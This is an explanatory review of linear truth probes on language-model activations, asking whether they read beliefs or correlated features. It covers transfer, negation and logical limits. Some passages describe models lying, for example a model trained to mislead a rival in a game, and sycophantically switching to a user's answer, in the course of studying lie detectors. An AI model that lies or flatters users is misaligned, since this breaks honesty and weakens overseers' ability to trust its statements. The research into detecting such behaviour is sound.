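# Do Linear Truth Probes Read a Language Model's Beliefs or Features That Correlate with Truth?

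## What a truth probe is and what its reading is taken to show

A linear truth probe is a simple classifier trained on a language model's internal activations to tell true statements from false ones. As the model processes a statement, researchers record some of the numbers it computes, and the probe uses them to classify the statement as true or false. The probe does not use the model's written answer.

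Researchers are interested in these probes because language models output falsehoods for different reasons. Marks and Tegmark observed in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) that a model sometimes outputs a falsehood because it has no better information, and at other times apparently has the information and outputs the falsehood anyway. The text can look the same in both cases. If a probe reads "false" while the model asserts the statement, a researcher might conclude that the model knew the statement was false. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), for example, uses linear probes as one measure of what a model believes after further training. Critics reply that a probe may instead have learned a feature that merely correlates with truth in its training data.

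### From a sentence to a vector

Today's language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes text in units called tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The model first replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers. It then passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which computes a new vector for every token from that token's current vector and those of the tokens before it. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's vector to assign a probability to every possible next token.

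*The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) studied two models, each with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation. In either model, a six-token sentence produces 192 activations, or nearly 800,000 numbers. A typical probe reads just one of those activations.

Researchers usually pick the last token because a token's activation in these models cannot depend on later tokens. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, give the example "The earth is round", where only the activation for "round" can draw on the whole sentence. If the model computes a judgement about the full statement, it can only store it there.

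Marks and Tegmark tested this by giving Llama-2-13B a prompt that claimed Chicago is in Canada and then asked the model to label the claim true or false. They replaced single activations with ones recorded when the prompt said "Toronto" instead of "Chicago", which makes the claim true. The model's answer shifted towards "TRUE" when they replaced activations at the city name, at the end of the statement, or at the end of the whole prompt, where the answer forms. The activations at the end of the statement were the natural place to look for a summary of its truth. In the larger 70B model, this pattern appeared for statements about cities but not for statements about Spanish translations.

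Researchers choose the layer largely by trial. Early layers mostly handle wording and syntax, and the last ones prepare the next token. When the models read statements, Azaria and Mitchell got their best results from layer 20 in one model and layer 16 in the other. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) also reports that accuracy peaks in the middle layers across the models it covers. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) compares probing to the way neuroscientists train linear classifiers on brain scans to decode what the brain represents at a given moment. Each point in a scan averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons, while a probe uses the model's exact activations.

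### Making and testing a probe

Building a probe starts with statements labelled true or false. Azaria and Mitchell made most of theirs from reference tables. For example, they used the row for hydrogen to write the true statement that its atomic number is 1, then made a false version by substituting 34 from another row. They collected 6,084 statements on six topics, ran each through the model and stored the activation for the final token.

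The next step is to fit the classifier. A linear probe multiplies each entry x of the activation by a weight w, adds up the products and compares the sum with a threshold t:

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > t means "true".

The weights define a direction in activation space, the truth direction, and the sum measures how far an activation lies along it. There are two common ways to find the weights. Logistic regression converts the sum into a probability and adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. A mass-mean probe needs no such search: its direction runs from the average activation of the false statements to the average activation of the true ones. Marks and Tegmark introduced it because logistic regression can tilt away from the direction along which the model encodes truth, if doing so reduces interference from another feature. (Azaria and Mitchell's own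 classifier was a small neural network, so it was a truth probe but not a linear one.)

Methods for training probes have changed little since. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes logistic regression on the final token, with 70% of each dataset used for training and 30% for testing. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* fits its probes on 1,600 statements about translations, number comparisons, cities and general facts, using only layers at least 40% of the way through the model.

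Accuracy, the share of statements a probe classifies correctly, depends on the threshold, but AUROC does not. AUROC is the probability that a random true statement scores above a random false one, so a perfect probe gets 1 and random guessing gets 0.5. Suppose three true statements score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three false ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. A threshold of 0.5 classifies four of the six correctly, and a threshold of 0.35 classifies five. The AUROC is about 0.89, because the true statement scores higher in eight of the nine possible true-false pairs. On sentences that the model had written itself, one of Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers had an AUROC of 0.76 but an accuracy of only 64% at a threshold of 0.5. Raising the threshold to about 0.88 increased accuracy to 71%.

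A probe with an AUROC far below 0.5 uses something related to truth but tends to rank false statements above true ones. Flipping the probe's sign turns an AUROC of 0.1 into 0.9, so the low score does not mean that the activation lacks the information.

A held-out portion of the same dataset is a weak test, because it shares the training data's quirks. Researchers therefore also measure transfer, a probe's performance on a different kind of dataset. Azaria and Mitchell trained on five topics and tested on the sixth. Average accuracy at the best layers was 71% for one model and 83% for the other. When they shuffled the labels at random, accuracy on the training data fell from 86% to 63%. The classifier was evidently using a real pattern in the activations and not just memorising answers, but these results don't identify the pattern.

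### From a reading to a lie

The goal of truth probes is older than the probes themselves. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagined an AI that guards a diamond and predicts what a camera will show. If a thief tampers with the camera so that the picture looks fine, the AI must take the tampering into account to predict that picture. They asked how to train a "reporter" that would disclose such knowledge. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find what models know, as distinct from what they say. Their method, contrast-consistent search, needs no labels and stayed accurate when misleading prompts made one model's answers less accurate. Azaria and Mitchell later used labelled data and proposed flagging any output that the model itself "believes" to be false. Linear probing is older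 still. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trace it to work by Alain and Bengio on image recognition.

The inference from a reading to a lie has four steps:

1. The model outputs a statement that is false.
2. The probe reads the activation for that statement as "false".
3. So the model represented the truth of the matter.
4. So the output was a lie and not an error.

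Steps 1 and 2 are observations, at least where someone can check the statement. The rival explanations attack the conclusions that follow.

| Rival explanation | Step under attack | What may have happened instead |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 3 | The probe follows a feature that matches truth only in affirmative sentences |
| Prominent features | 3 | The probe found whatever varies most between the training texts |
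| Text probability | 3 | The reading reflects how likely the wording is, or which answer is coming |
| Dataset artifacts | 3 | The wording or format of the training statements gives the label away |
| Popular opinion | 3 | The activation encodes what people generally believe |
| Context and instructions | 3 and 4 | The reading follows the prompt or an assigned role |
| Unused information | 4 | The activation contains the truth, but the model did not use it |

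Step 4 also needs a definition of lying. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) start from the usual definition, which is stating something one believes to be false. Because a model can play many characters with conflicting beliefs, they tie the definition to the model's default belief, which is what its ordinary assistant persona says consistently when it has no incentive to lie. To establish this belief, they sampled five answers to each question and dropped the questions that the assistant got wrong. *Did you lie?* (2026) also keeps only cases in which the model knows the true answer under a benign prompt, and *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) identifies lies by comparing the model's statements with beliefs it expresses consistently across related questions. All three papers use the model's behaviour as evidence that it knew better, whereas the inference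 above relies on the probe alone for that evidence.

### Truth, correctness and belief

"Truth" has several meanings in this literature. Input truth is whether a statement the model reads is true, and output correctness is whether an answer the model gives is right. Marks and Tegmark study only input truth. By their definition, the text "What country is Paris in? France" has no truth value, although the answer is correct. They also exclude obedience to instructions. A model that is told to answer wrongly and says Paris is in Egypt has obeyed, but its output is false.

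Researchers often train a probe on statements the model reads and then apply it to statements the model writes. In Azaria and Mitchell's experiment, the layer that gave 71% accuracy on read statements gave 60% on written ones. Part of the gap may come from how the statements were labeled. Their judges marked as false a generated sentence saying that Lima averages one hour of sunshine a day, which is true in winter.

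A statement's truth can also differ from the model's belief about it, so a probe's accuracy in predicting truth doesn't establish that it reads belief. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, which models often answer wrongly and with confidence. Supervised probes of answer correctness scored 0.80 to 0.94, against 0.44 to 0.64 for measures taken from the model's output. If a model holds a misconception, a probe that reads its beliefs should give the wrong answer too. A probe that still gives the right answer may be extracting it from information that the model does not treat as its answer.

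Levinstein and Herrmann compare a probe to an investor whose uncle is reliably wrong about share prices. The investor can forecast well by reversing everything the uncle says, but the forecasts are not the uncle's opinions. A probe is similarly trained to match labels, so its output can be informative without being what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann add that the model would at least have to use the information for it to count as a belief.

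Probes pick up more than the model's stated confidence. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) compares the two on the half of the items about which each model was most confident. On Marks and Tegmark's datasets, a logistic regression probe predicted truth better than the model's confidence did in all fifteen models, and a mass-mean probe did so in eleven. This is evidence against the view that probes only pick up stated confidence, but it does not identify the extra information.

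### The identification problem

Christiano and colleagues had already described the underlying difficulty. They contrasted a "direct translator", which reports what the AI knows, with a "human simulator", which gives the answer a human would reach from the same video. If humans label the training examples without mistakes, both reporters give the same answers on all of them, so training does not favor the direct translator.

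A truth probe has the same ambiguity because it learns to predict the label. Levinstein and Herrmann list properties that could match the labels on a clean dataset as well as truth does. Some are narrower than truth, such as "true and contains no negation", "true and commonly believed", or true and written in the style of Wikipedia. These match the labels when every true statement in the data has the extra property. Others are broader, such as "true or asserted in textbooks", and match the labels when no false statement in the data has the extra property. Others don't involve truth at all, such as acceptance by the scientific community or "believed by person X". The human simulator belongs to this last group, with the labeller as person X.

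A few statements show how the candidates differ. "Word association" here means that a statement's main terms often occur together. Marks and Tegmark suspected that some probes track this feature.

| Statement | True? | Commonly believed? | Strong word association? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | yes | yes | yes |
| Paris is in Vietnam. | no | no | no |
| Paris is not in France. | no | no | yes |
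| Paris is not in Vietnam. | yes | yes | no |
| Bats are blind. | no | yes | yes |
| Bats can see. | yes | no | no |

On the two affirmative statements about Paris, all three properties agree, so a probe that followed any of them would score 100%. A probe that follows word association gets both negated statements wrong. A probe that follows common belief gets those right and fails only on the two statements about bats. Even the statements about bats do not isolate the model's own belief, because if the model shares the misconception, a probe that read its beliefs perfectly would also get both wrong.

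More varied data helps up to a point. Levinstein and Herrmann compare the problem to an image classifier that has only seen cows on grass and camels on sand, and so calls a cow on sand a camel. Adding photographs of cows on sand can correct this. For truth, the corresponding examples are statements whose truth differs from what most people or textbooks say, or is hard to verify, and researchers find these the hardest to label with confidence. Marks and Tegmark deliberately chose simple, uncontroversial statements, and accept that their data cannot separate truth from "commonly believed" or "verifiable".

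*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes stricter tests for a probe. For instance, a probe should work across domains and abstain on statements that are neither true nor false or that the model could not have learned about. Each test rules out the candidate features that give a different answer from truth on the test items.

The ambiguity can also lead to badly wrong readings. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, trained Gemma-2-9B on a game in which it should report a secret bit (0 or 1) truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In the ally rounds, the true bit and the answer the game calls for are always identical, so a probe trained only on those rounds could be tracking either, which Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing. In the rival rounds the two are opposites. There, at the model's final layer, the probe's AUROC was 0.006 for the truth and therefore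 0.994 for the called-for answer. A probe trained on both kinds of round scored 1.000 for the truth on the same activations. The true bit was still recoverable, so it would be a mistake to read the 0.006 as a sign that the model had learned to hide or discard it. However, the prompt had stated the bit outright, and Jayabahu does not treat its recovery as evidence that the model believed or used it.

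## The evidence for a shared truth direction and how far it transfers

Most of the evidence for a shared truth direction comes from probes that transfer between topics. If a probe trained on statements about cities also separates true from false statements about Spanish words, it is less likely to depend on something peculiar to cities, because few features besides truth vary in the same way across such different material. The central study is still Marks and Tegmark's, which covers Meta's Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

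### Statements from templates

Marks and Tegmark asked whether a model has one representation of truth for statements that differ in topic and structure. They generated each dataset from a fixed template so that little besides truth varies within it, and they made the datasets differ sharply from one another.

| Dataset | Template or example |
|---|---|
| Cities | The city of Baghdad is in China. (false) |
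| Negated cities | The city of [city] is not in [country]. |
| Spanish translations | The Spanish word "silla" means "neighbor". (false) |
| Negated translations | The Spanish word "nariz" does not mean "giraffe". (true) |
| Larger than | Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four. (false) |
| Smaller than | [number] is smaller than [number]. |
| Conjunctions | It is the case both that [city statement] and that [city statement]. |
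| Disjunctions | It is the case either that [city statement] or that [city statement]. |

They took some care to keep the wording from revealing the labels. For each city they wrote one true and one false statement, sampling the false countries in proportion to how often they appear in the true statements. Otherwise, most statements ending in "China" would have been true. Marks, who speaks Spanish, checked the translations by hand and deleted ambiguous words. Each half of a conjunction is independently true with probability 1/√2, or about 0.71, so half of the conjunctions are true (0.71 × 0.71 ≈ 0.5).

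Further tests used three messier datasets from earlier work: claims about companies, general claims written by GPT-3 and labelled by people, and short factual statements on many subjects. One debatable item labelled true is that tomatoes are not actually a vegetable.

### Plotting the activations

For the 13B model, Marks and Tegmark recorded layer 15 activations at the statement's full stop, where the patching experiment had pointed to a summary of the statement's truth. A probe at the end of the whole prompt could have detected the model's upcoming answer instead. They also removed the patching prompt's labelled examples so that the text did not prompt the model to judge truth.

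Marks and Tegmark then plotted the activations with principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it. These two directions are the axes of the plot, and the method doesn't use the true/false labels. In the 13B and 70B models, true and false statements from the curated datasets formed visibly separate groups. Truth, or something close to it, was therefore among the largest differences between the activations, partly because the design of the datasets left little else to vary. When they took the activations at the last word of each statement instead of the full stop, some plots grouped the statements by that word. Statements ending in "China", for example, appeared together whether they were true or false.

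The plots also show that the main direction for the cities data separated true from false statements in several other datasets, including messy ones. The results for number comparisons varied with model size. In the 7B model, statements clustered by surface features such as the presence of the word "eighty". In the 13B model, true and false statements separated cleanly for both "larger than" and "smaller than", but in opposite directions. In the 70B model, they separated along a common direction. The directions for cities and negated cities changed similarly across the layers of the 13B model, from opposed in the early layers to perpendicular and finally aligned.

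Marks and Tegmark explain these patterns by supposing that two features are present at once. One matches truth in both datasets, while the other, such as the close association between "Beijing" and "China", matches truth in one dataset and falsehood in the other. In an invented example, truth is 1 or −1 on one coordinate and association is 3 or −3 on a second. Among plain statements about cities, true ones lie at (1, 3) and false ones at (−1, −3), so a probe whose direction runs from the false to the true weighs association three times as heavily as truth. Negation reverses the association, putting true statements at (1, −3) and false ones at (−1, 3). The probe gets every negated statement wrong, although the truth coordinate alone would separate them perfectly. If the probe trains on both kinds of statement together, association averages out and the probe's direction depends only on truth.

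On this account, small models represent surface features, larger ones represent concepts such as close association, and the largest represent something as general as truth. The plots are consistent with this account but don't prove it, because a general feature other than truth would produce the same plots.

### The mass-mean probe

The probe in that example is a mass-mean probe. Its direction is

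θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

where μ⁺ is the average activation of the true statements and μ⁻ that of the false ones. To score a new activation x, the probe first subtracts the average of the whole dataset and then computes the weighted sum θᵀx. A positive result means "true".

Logistic regression gets the truth direction wrong when another feature's direction is not at right angles to it. Suppose that truth sets the first of two coordinates to 1 or −1, and that an unrelated feature adds the same widely varying amount s to both coordinates. True statements then lie at (1 + s, s) and false ones at (−1 + s, s). Subtracting the second coordinate from the first separates them best, because it gives 1 for every true statement and −1 for every false one. Logistic regression therefore returns the direction (1, −1), whose second weight cancels the unrelated feature. This is 45 degrees away from the truth direction,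 (1, 0). Subtracting the average of the false statements from the average of the true ones gives (2, 0), which points in the truth direction.

The mass-mean probe does worse as a classifier, though. A true statement with s = −2 has a first coordinate of −1, so the probe classifies it as false. Marks and Tegmark correct for this by computing θᵀΣ⁻¹x, where Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the coordinates vary, singly and together, among statements with the same label. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to directions in which such statements differ a lot. In the example, if each coordinate has a little random noise, the correction turns (2, 0) into almost a multiple of (1, −1). Marks and Tegmark prove that if both classes follow bell-shaped distributions with the same covariance, the corrected probe matches logistic regression given unlimited data. Unlike logistic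 regression, their method keeps the direction of the feature separate from the best rule for classifying. They applied the correction only when testing on held-out statements from the training dataset, because another dataset may vary in other ways.

The argument relies on the second feature, s, being unrelated to truth. If s tends to be higher for true statements, the difference between the averages also contains s, so a mass-mean probe is as vulnerable to confounds as any other probe.

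### Transfer in Llama-2

Marks and Tegmark trained probes on statements about cities or number comparisons, with and without the opposite statements, and tested them on every other dataset. They used the mass-mean probe, logistic regression and contrast-consistent search. With all three, probes trained on "larger than" and "smaller than" statements together classified more than 95% of the Spanish translation statements correctly in the 13B and 70B models, even though the translations and number comparisons share no topic or template.

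Average accuracy across the test sets rose with model size. Mass-mean probes did worse than the others in the 7B model and about as well in the two larger models. In those two, they also had more effect on the model's answers when used to alter its activations. Adding opposite statements to the training data improved transfer, as expected from the example with association. Most of the gain for cities came on other negated statements, while the gain for number comparisons extended to datasets with a quite different structure. Probes trained on text that was probable or improbable but stated no facts transferred poorly.

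Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, restates some of the mass-mean accuracies as figures:

| Trained on | Tested on | 13B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger than and smaller than | Spanish translations | 97% | 97% |
| Cities and negated cities | Negated translations | 96% | 99% |
| Larger than | Smaller than | 7% | 55% |
| Cities | Negated cities | 75% | 37% |

The first two results are strong evidence of a shared feature, and a classifier that saw only the wording scored about 50% on both. The third result, an accuracy of 7%, means that the probe separated true statements from false ones well but reversed the labels, as the plots for the 13B model suggest. The reversal is gone in the 70B model, but accuracy is only about chance. On negated cities, accuracy was lower for the larger model than for the smaller one. Transfer therefore improves with scale on average, but not for every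 pair of datasets.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

All of these statements are simple facts about the world. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, asked whether a shared direction also covers other kinds of truth. Their main model was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a later chat model. They compared five types of statement:

- definitional, such as "A triangle has three sides";
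- empirical, such as the claim that water boils at 100°C at sea level;
- logical, such as the claim that if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C;
- fictional, such as the claim that Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor;
- ethical, where the model's reply judges whether an action is wrong.

Another model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote the first four types. It made the false versions by adding "not", changing a quantity or substituting a wrong name, so that no single kind of change marks a statement as false. Ying and colleagues presented each statement as the assistant's reply to a request for a fact, averaged the activations over the reply and fitted a logistic regression at layer 33.

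Probes trained on any one type of truth scored above 0.95 AUROC on that type and transferred well to the other four, with an AUROC of 0.99 from definitional to empirical truth. The probes also succeeded on fiction. A probe that classifies the claim that someone carried a ring to Mordor as true cannot be tracking only real-world truth, because the event is fictional. A feature such as "agrees with the accepted account" would fit all the results equally well.

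The same probes did much worse on two datasets about lying. The first covered sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear. Ying and colleagues asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked them again with a biography of an expert user who named an answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, which it did in 8.5% of cases, they counted the reply as a sycophantic lie. For honest comparisons, they used cases with the same biography and question in which the user named the model's original answer and the model kept it.

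For the second dataset, Ying and colleagues instructed the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. A user would then expect falsehoods, so the researchers labelled the true statements as lies and the false ones as honest. They call this expectation-inverted lying.

Probes trained on the five types of truth scored about 0.55 on both datasets, barely better than chance. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on the five types. This is below chance because the training labels counted true statements as lies, so a probe that picked up literal truth learned it with the sign reversed. Flipping the sign gives 0.72, which suggests that literal truth was part of what the probe learned.

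The 0.55 is harder to interpret. The ordinary probes would have scored close to 0 on these reversed labels if they tracked literal truth under the dishonest instruction, and close to 1 if they tracked honesty as Ying and colleagues define it. For sycophancy, there is also some doubt about whether a changed answer is a lie, because a model might sensibly defer to a physicist. The model switched more often when it was less confident or had first answered incorrectly. Ying and colleagues repeated the test using only questions the model had first answered correctly and got the same result. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because a model that first answered correctly can still be persuaded that it was wrong.

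Post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a chat assistant, seems to contribute to the failure. Ying and colleagues trained probes on four of the truth types, excluding the ethical one, and tested them on sycophancy. The probes scored 0.74 on the raw versions of both Llama 70B and Llama 8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 on the chat versions. For two of Alibaba's Qwen models, the same drop appeared only when the probes were trained with a stronger penalty on large weights. Ying and colleagues suggest that post-training makes the model represent sycophancy less like other forms of untruth, and that this may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. Their comparison shows that the activations change, but they did not test whether that change causes the behaviour.

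A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one of them. Ying and colleagues take this as proof that general directions exist even where probes trained on a single dataset fail to find them. But the labels of the expectation-inverted data conflict with those of the other datasets, so the joint probe has to score a true statement as truthful in an ordinary reply and as a lie under the dishonest instruction. Its scores therefore don't track the literal truth of the statement. The probe may also combine several features, each useful for a different part of the data.

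### Correct answers instead of true statements

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, reached the most sceptical conclusion about universality. They tested whether probes could predict the correctness of a model's own answers. The model, mainly Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, answered questions, a second model marked each answer right or wrong against a reference, and the probe predicted the mark from the activation at the end of the answer. The seven datasets included general knowledge, biology and mathematics. Probes for the three general-knowledge datasets transferred to one another, but those for biology and mathematics did not transfer to the other datasets.

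Azizian and colleagues compared directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors pointing the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Most pairs of probes were below 0.5, and the pair that transferred best was above 0.7. "Orthogonal" is too strong a word for these values, since a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, while two random directions in this model's 3,584-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value.

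They also trained sparse probes, in which a penalty forces most of the weights to zero. These were as accurate as the ordinary probes, but for most pairs of tasks, the two sparse probes shared fewer than 15% of the activation entries they used. This low overlap is limited evidence that the probes rely on different features, because when several entries carry the same information, a sparse method keeps one and drops the others almost arbitrarily.

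Their experiments on mixed training data are more persuasive. Probes trained on six tasks did clearly worse on the seventh than a probe trained on that task. A nonlinear classifier trained on the six also did worse, as did the best weighted combination of the six separate directions, even though its weights were fitted with labels from the seventh task.

A probe trained on all seven tasks performed nearly as well as the task-specific probes, but adding up the seven separately trained directions worked about as well. Seven unrelated directions would produce the same result, because adding directions at right angles to each other preserves what each one measures. The jointly trained probe's success is therefore poor evidence of a single shared feature. A better test leaves one kind of data out of training, and the probes failed to generalize to the omitted kind.

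It is unclear how far this applies to statements that a model reads. A model may get a trivia question wrong because it lacks the fact, and a word problem wrong because it made a calculation error. The internal signs of these errors could well differ even if the model has a single way of representing that a statement it reads is false.

Other work on answer correctness has found a similar pattern. In *The Confidence Manifold*, probes trained on one question set scored between 0.39 and 0.66 on others, and joint training raised the scores to between 0.73 and 0.91 in chat models with at least a billion parameters. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) compared directions for science questions, high-school biology and common misconceptions. In two small models, every cosine similarity between these directions was below 0.15 in absolute value, while in a third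 model the directions partly aligned.

Low cosines can mislead, however. Ying and colleagues found values near zero even for pairs of datasets between which probes transferred almost perfectly. The activations in their model have 8,192 entries but vary mainly along fewer than a hundred directions. Two probes can disagree in the thousands of directions where almost nothing varies and still give the same readings. They therefore weighted the comparison by the covariance Σ of the test data:

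cos_Σ(w₁, w₂) = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / (√(w₁ᵀΣw₁) · √(w₂ᵀΣw₂))

Here w₁ and w₂ are the directions of the two probes. This measure accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer between datasets, against 56% for the ordinary cosine. The close fit is partly expected, because the formula amounts to the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If one probe is nearly perfect on that data, agreeing with it is almost the same as being accurate. The result explains little about why probes transfer, but it does show that probes at right angles in the raw space don't necessarily track separate kinds of truth.

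### More capable models and harder statements

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attribute much of the variation in transfer to differences between models. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions, counting any AUROC above 0.5 as a success. The probes succeeded on no topics in Llama-2-7B, four each in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B and all six in its chat version. The type of probe hardly mattered for the more capable models. They conclude that a consistent truth direction exists only in sufficiently capable models.

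The threshold of 0.5 is low, and part of the trend may come from the choice of layer. Bao and colleagues used layer 12 or 13 for the 8B models. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* reports that, in the chat version, probes trained on affirmative statements fail on negated ones in the early layers but do well on them from the middle layers on. Probing a slightly later layer might have made the smaller model look more consistent.

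As a control, Bao and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights. Probes then scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on statements about animals, compared with 1.0 for the trained model, so the probes alone had not created the pattern. In the trained 8B model, probes fitted to simple statements and their negations also transferred to conjunctions, disjunctions and question answering. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, these probes beat probes trained on MMLU itself, which is evidence against each task having its own separate direction. On trivia questions, Bao and colleagues sampled many answers from the model, of which 55% were correct. When they kept the 80% that the probe rated as more likely true than false, 64% were correct, so the probe improved accuracy but was far from a reliable filter.

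Difficulty also limits how far a truth direction transfers. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* varies the number of steps needed to check a statement while keeping the subject matter the same. All the factual statements are about where cities are located, and the calculations use whole numbers below 100.

| Task | Example |
|---|---|
| One fact | The city of Paris is in France. |
| Two facts | A statement placing Paris in France, joined by "and" to one placing Dortmund in Germany. |
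| Counting over two cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille. |
| Counting over five cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund. |
| One operation | 37 + 15 = 52. |
| Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48. |
| Three operations | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13. |

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes for the facts and for the two-city lists were almost perfect when tested on the task they were trained on. The score fell to 0.82 for five-city lists, with nearly all of the drop occurring between two and three cities. The model can check two cities separately, as it would for a conjunction, but it has to keep count for a longer list. A probe trained on two-city lists scored only 0.57 on five-city lists.

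Arithmetic showed the same decline. Probes trained on one operation did well on new examples of the same kind and worse with each added operation. Probes trained on two operations scored below 0.65 on three. The truth of a calculation also became readable in later layers than the truth of a simple fact. Yet at layer 25, a probe trained on single operations scored 0.96 on the statements about one or two facts, including negated ones. Here, changing the subject lowered scores less than adding steps within the same subject.

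The harder statements are also longer, which may account for some of the effect, and the largest model had only 9 billion parameters. The study also did not check whether the models could answer the harder items. If a model has not worked out the result by the end of a long calculation, it has no belief about the statement for a probe to find, and the probe should score low. Failure to work out the answer cannot be the whole explanation for the five-city lists, because a probe trained on them reached 0.82. The activations held some information about the answer that the probe from the easier task missed.

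### Why transfer alone cannot settle the question

A probe can fail on new data even when the model has a general representation of truth. In the invented example with association, one coordinate encodes truth perfectly in both datasets, yet a probe can still fail completely. Training selects a direction only for how well it fits the training data, and in a space with thousands of dimensions, many directions usually fit. The selected direction may be a mixture in which features specific to the dataset outweigh the general truth feature.

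Ying and colleagues tried to separate the parts of such mixtures. They trained a probe on all their datasets, removed its direction from every activation, trained another on what remained, and repeated the process. This gave five orthogonal directions, each accurate across all the datasets. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on a scenario in which a model conceals insider trading. They then removed these directions, along with others that several datasets shared, and trained new probes on single datasets. Most of these probes still worked on their own dataset but performed at about chance on the others.

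In another experiment, Ying and colleagues erased everything a linear probe could use to classify one type of truth. Probes for the other types stayed accurate on their own data. When tested on further types, some still transferred and others failed, depending on which type had been erased. The researchers conclude that directions exist at every degree of generality, with some working on all the datasets and others on only a few or one. This would explain how different groups could find both good and bad transfer, sometimes in the same model. However, the general directions come from joint training, so they may still be combinations of narrower ones, a possibility the researchers also consider.

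Good transfer shows that the datasets share a feature, but that feature could be wide acceptance rather than truth, since "widely accepted" fits nearly all of these labels as well as "true" does. Adding more uncontroversial subjects, such as Spanish words or fiction, rules out features specific to one subject but doesn't separate truth from acceptance. Bao and colleagues concede that their probes probably capture an overlap between the two, since language models learn largely by imitating what people write.

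### An argument from logic

In *Truth is not a direction*, Jansma (2026) argues that no complete truth probe can exist. The argument adapts Alfred Tarski's theorem that a sufficiently expressive language cannot define truth for all of its own sentences. Jansma's version uses the sentence "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE." If the probe scores this sentence as false, the sentence is true, and if the probe scores it as true, the sentence is false, so the probe is wrong either way. The argument applies to any probe that English can describe, linear or not.

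Using degrees of truth only partly avoids the contradiction. A probe could consistently give "This sentence is not true" a score of one half, because its negation would also score one half. But "This sentence has truth score less than 0.5" brings the contradiction back. Jansma also tested paradoxical sentences on a small probe for Qwen3.5-4B, trained on 120 sentences. The probe classified 94% of 36 new sentences correctly, but its scores for the paradoxical ones were scattered. It had no trouble with "This sentence is written in English", which refers to itself without creating a paradox.

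The argument is sound, but it only rules out a probe that is right about every sentence in English. It gives no reason to expect errors on sentences that don't refer to the probe, such as those about cities or medicines.

It also doesn't apply to a probe that is meant to report what a model believes. Suppose such a probe is given the sentence "The probe reads this sentence as not believed." If the probe reads it as not believed, the sentence is true, but the reading can still be correct because the model need not believe every true sentence. If the probe reads it as believed, the sentence is false, but the reading can still be correct because the model may hold a false belief. A contradiction would follow only if the model were always right about the probe's readings.

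## Negated sentences

If a probe measures belief, its output should reverse when "not" is added to a sentence. Anyone who believes that Paris is in France disbelieves that Paris is not in France, and formal theories of belief that cover a statement also cover its negation. Levinstein and Herrmann therefore used negation as a basic test of truth probes, applying it to the classifier that Azaria and Mitchell had trained on data containing few negated sentences.

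### The first test

Azaria and Mitchell expected models to represent whether a statement is true because that affects what comes next in a text. For example, after "The sun orbits the Earth", a model is more likely to add that this is an old misconception. Their classifier passes an activation through three layers of 256, 128 and 64 artificial neurons and outputs a number between 0 and 1. When prompted with three or five labelled examples, OPT-6.7B, one of the two models they studied, judged about 54% of statements correctly, compared with 71% for the classifier.

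They also published scores for a few sentences outside the dataset, two of them negated. "Humans don't need water" scored 0.03 and "Jennifer Aniston is not an actress" scored 0.08. Both sentences are false, so the low scores are correct, but a classifier that gave every negated sentence a low score would also have got them right.

Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the classifier for LLaMA 30b, a larger model with 60 layers, and added 10,000 statements about capital cities to the training data. For each dataset and layer they trained ten probes and kept the most accurate. They then negated statements from two of the original datasets, scientific facts and companies, to get sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true. The table gives the accuracies for scientific facts.

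| Layer | Affirmative facts | Negated facts, few negations in training | Negated facts, negated company statements added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 0.810 | 0.373 | 0.601 |
| 56 | 0.821 | 0.373 | 0.568 |
| 60 (last) | 0.826 | 0.408 | 0.526 |

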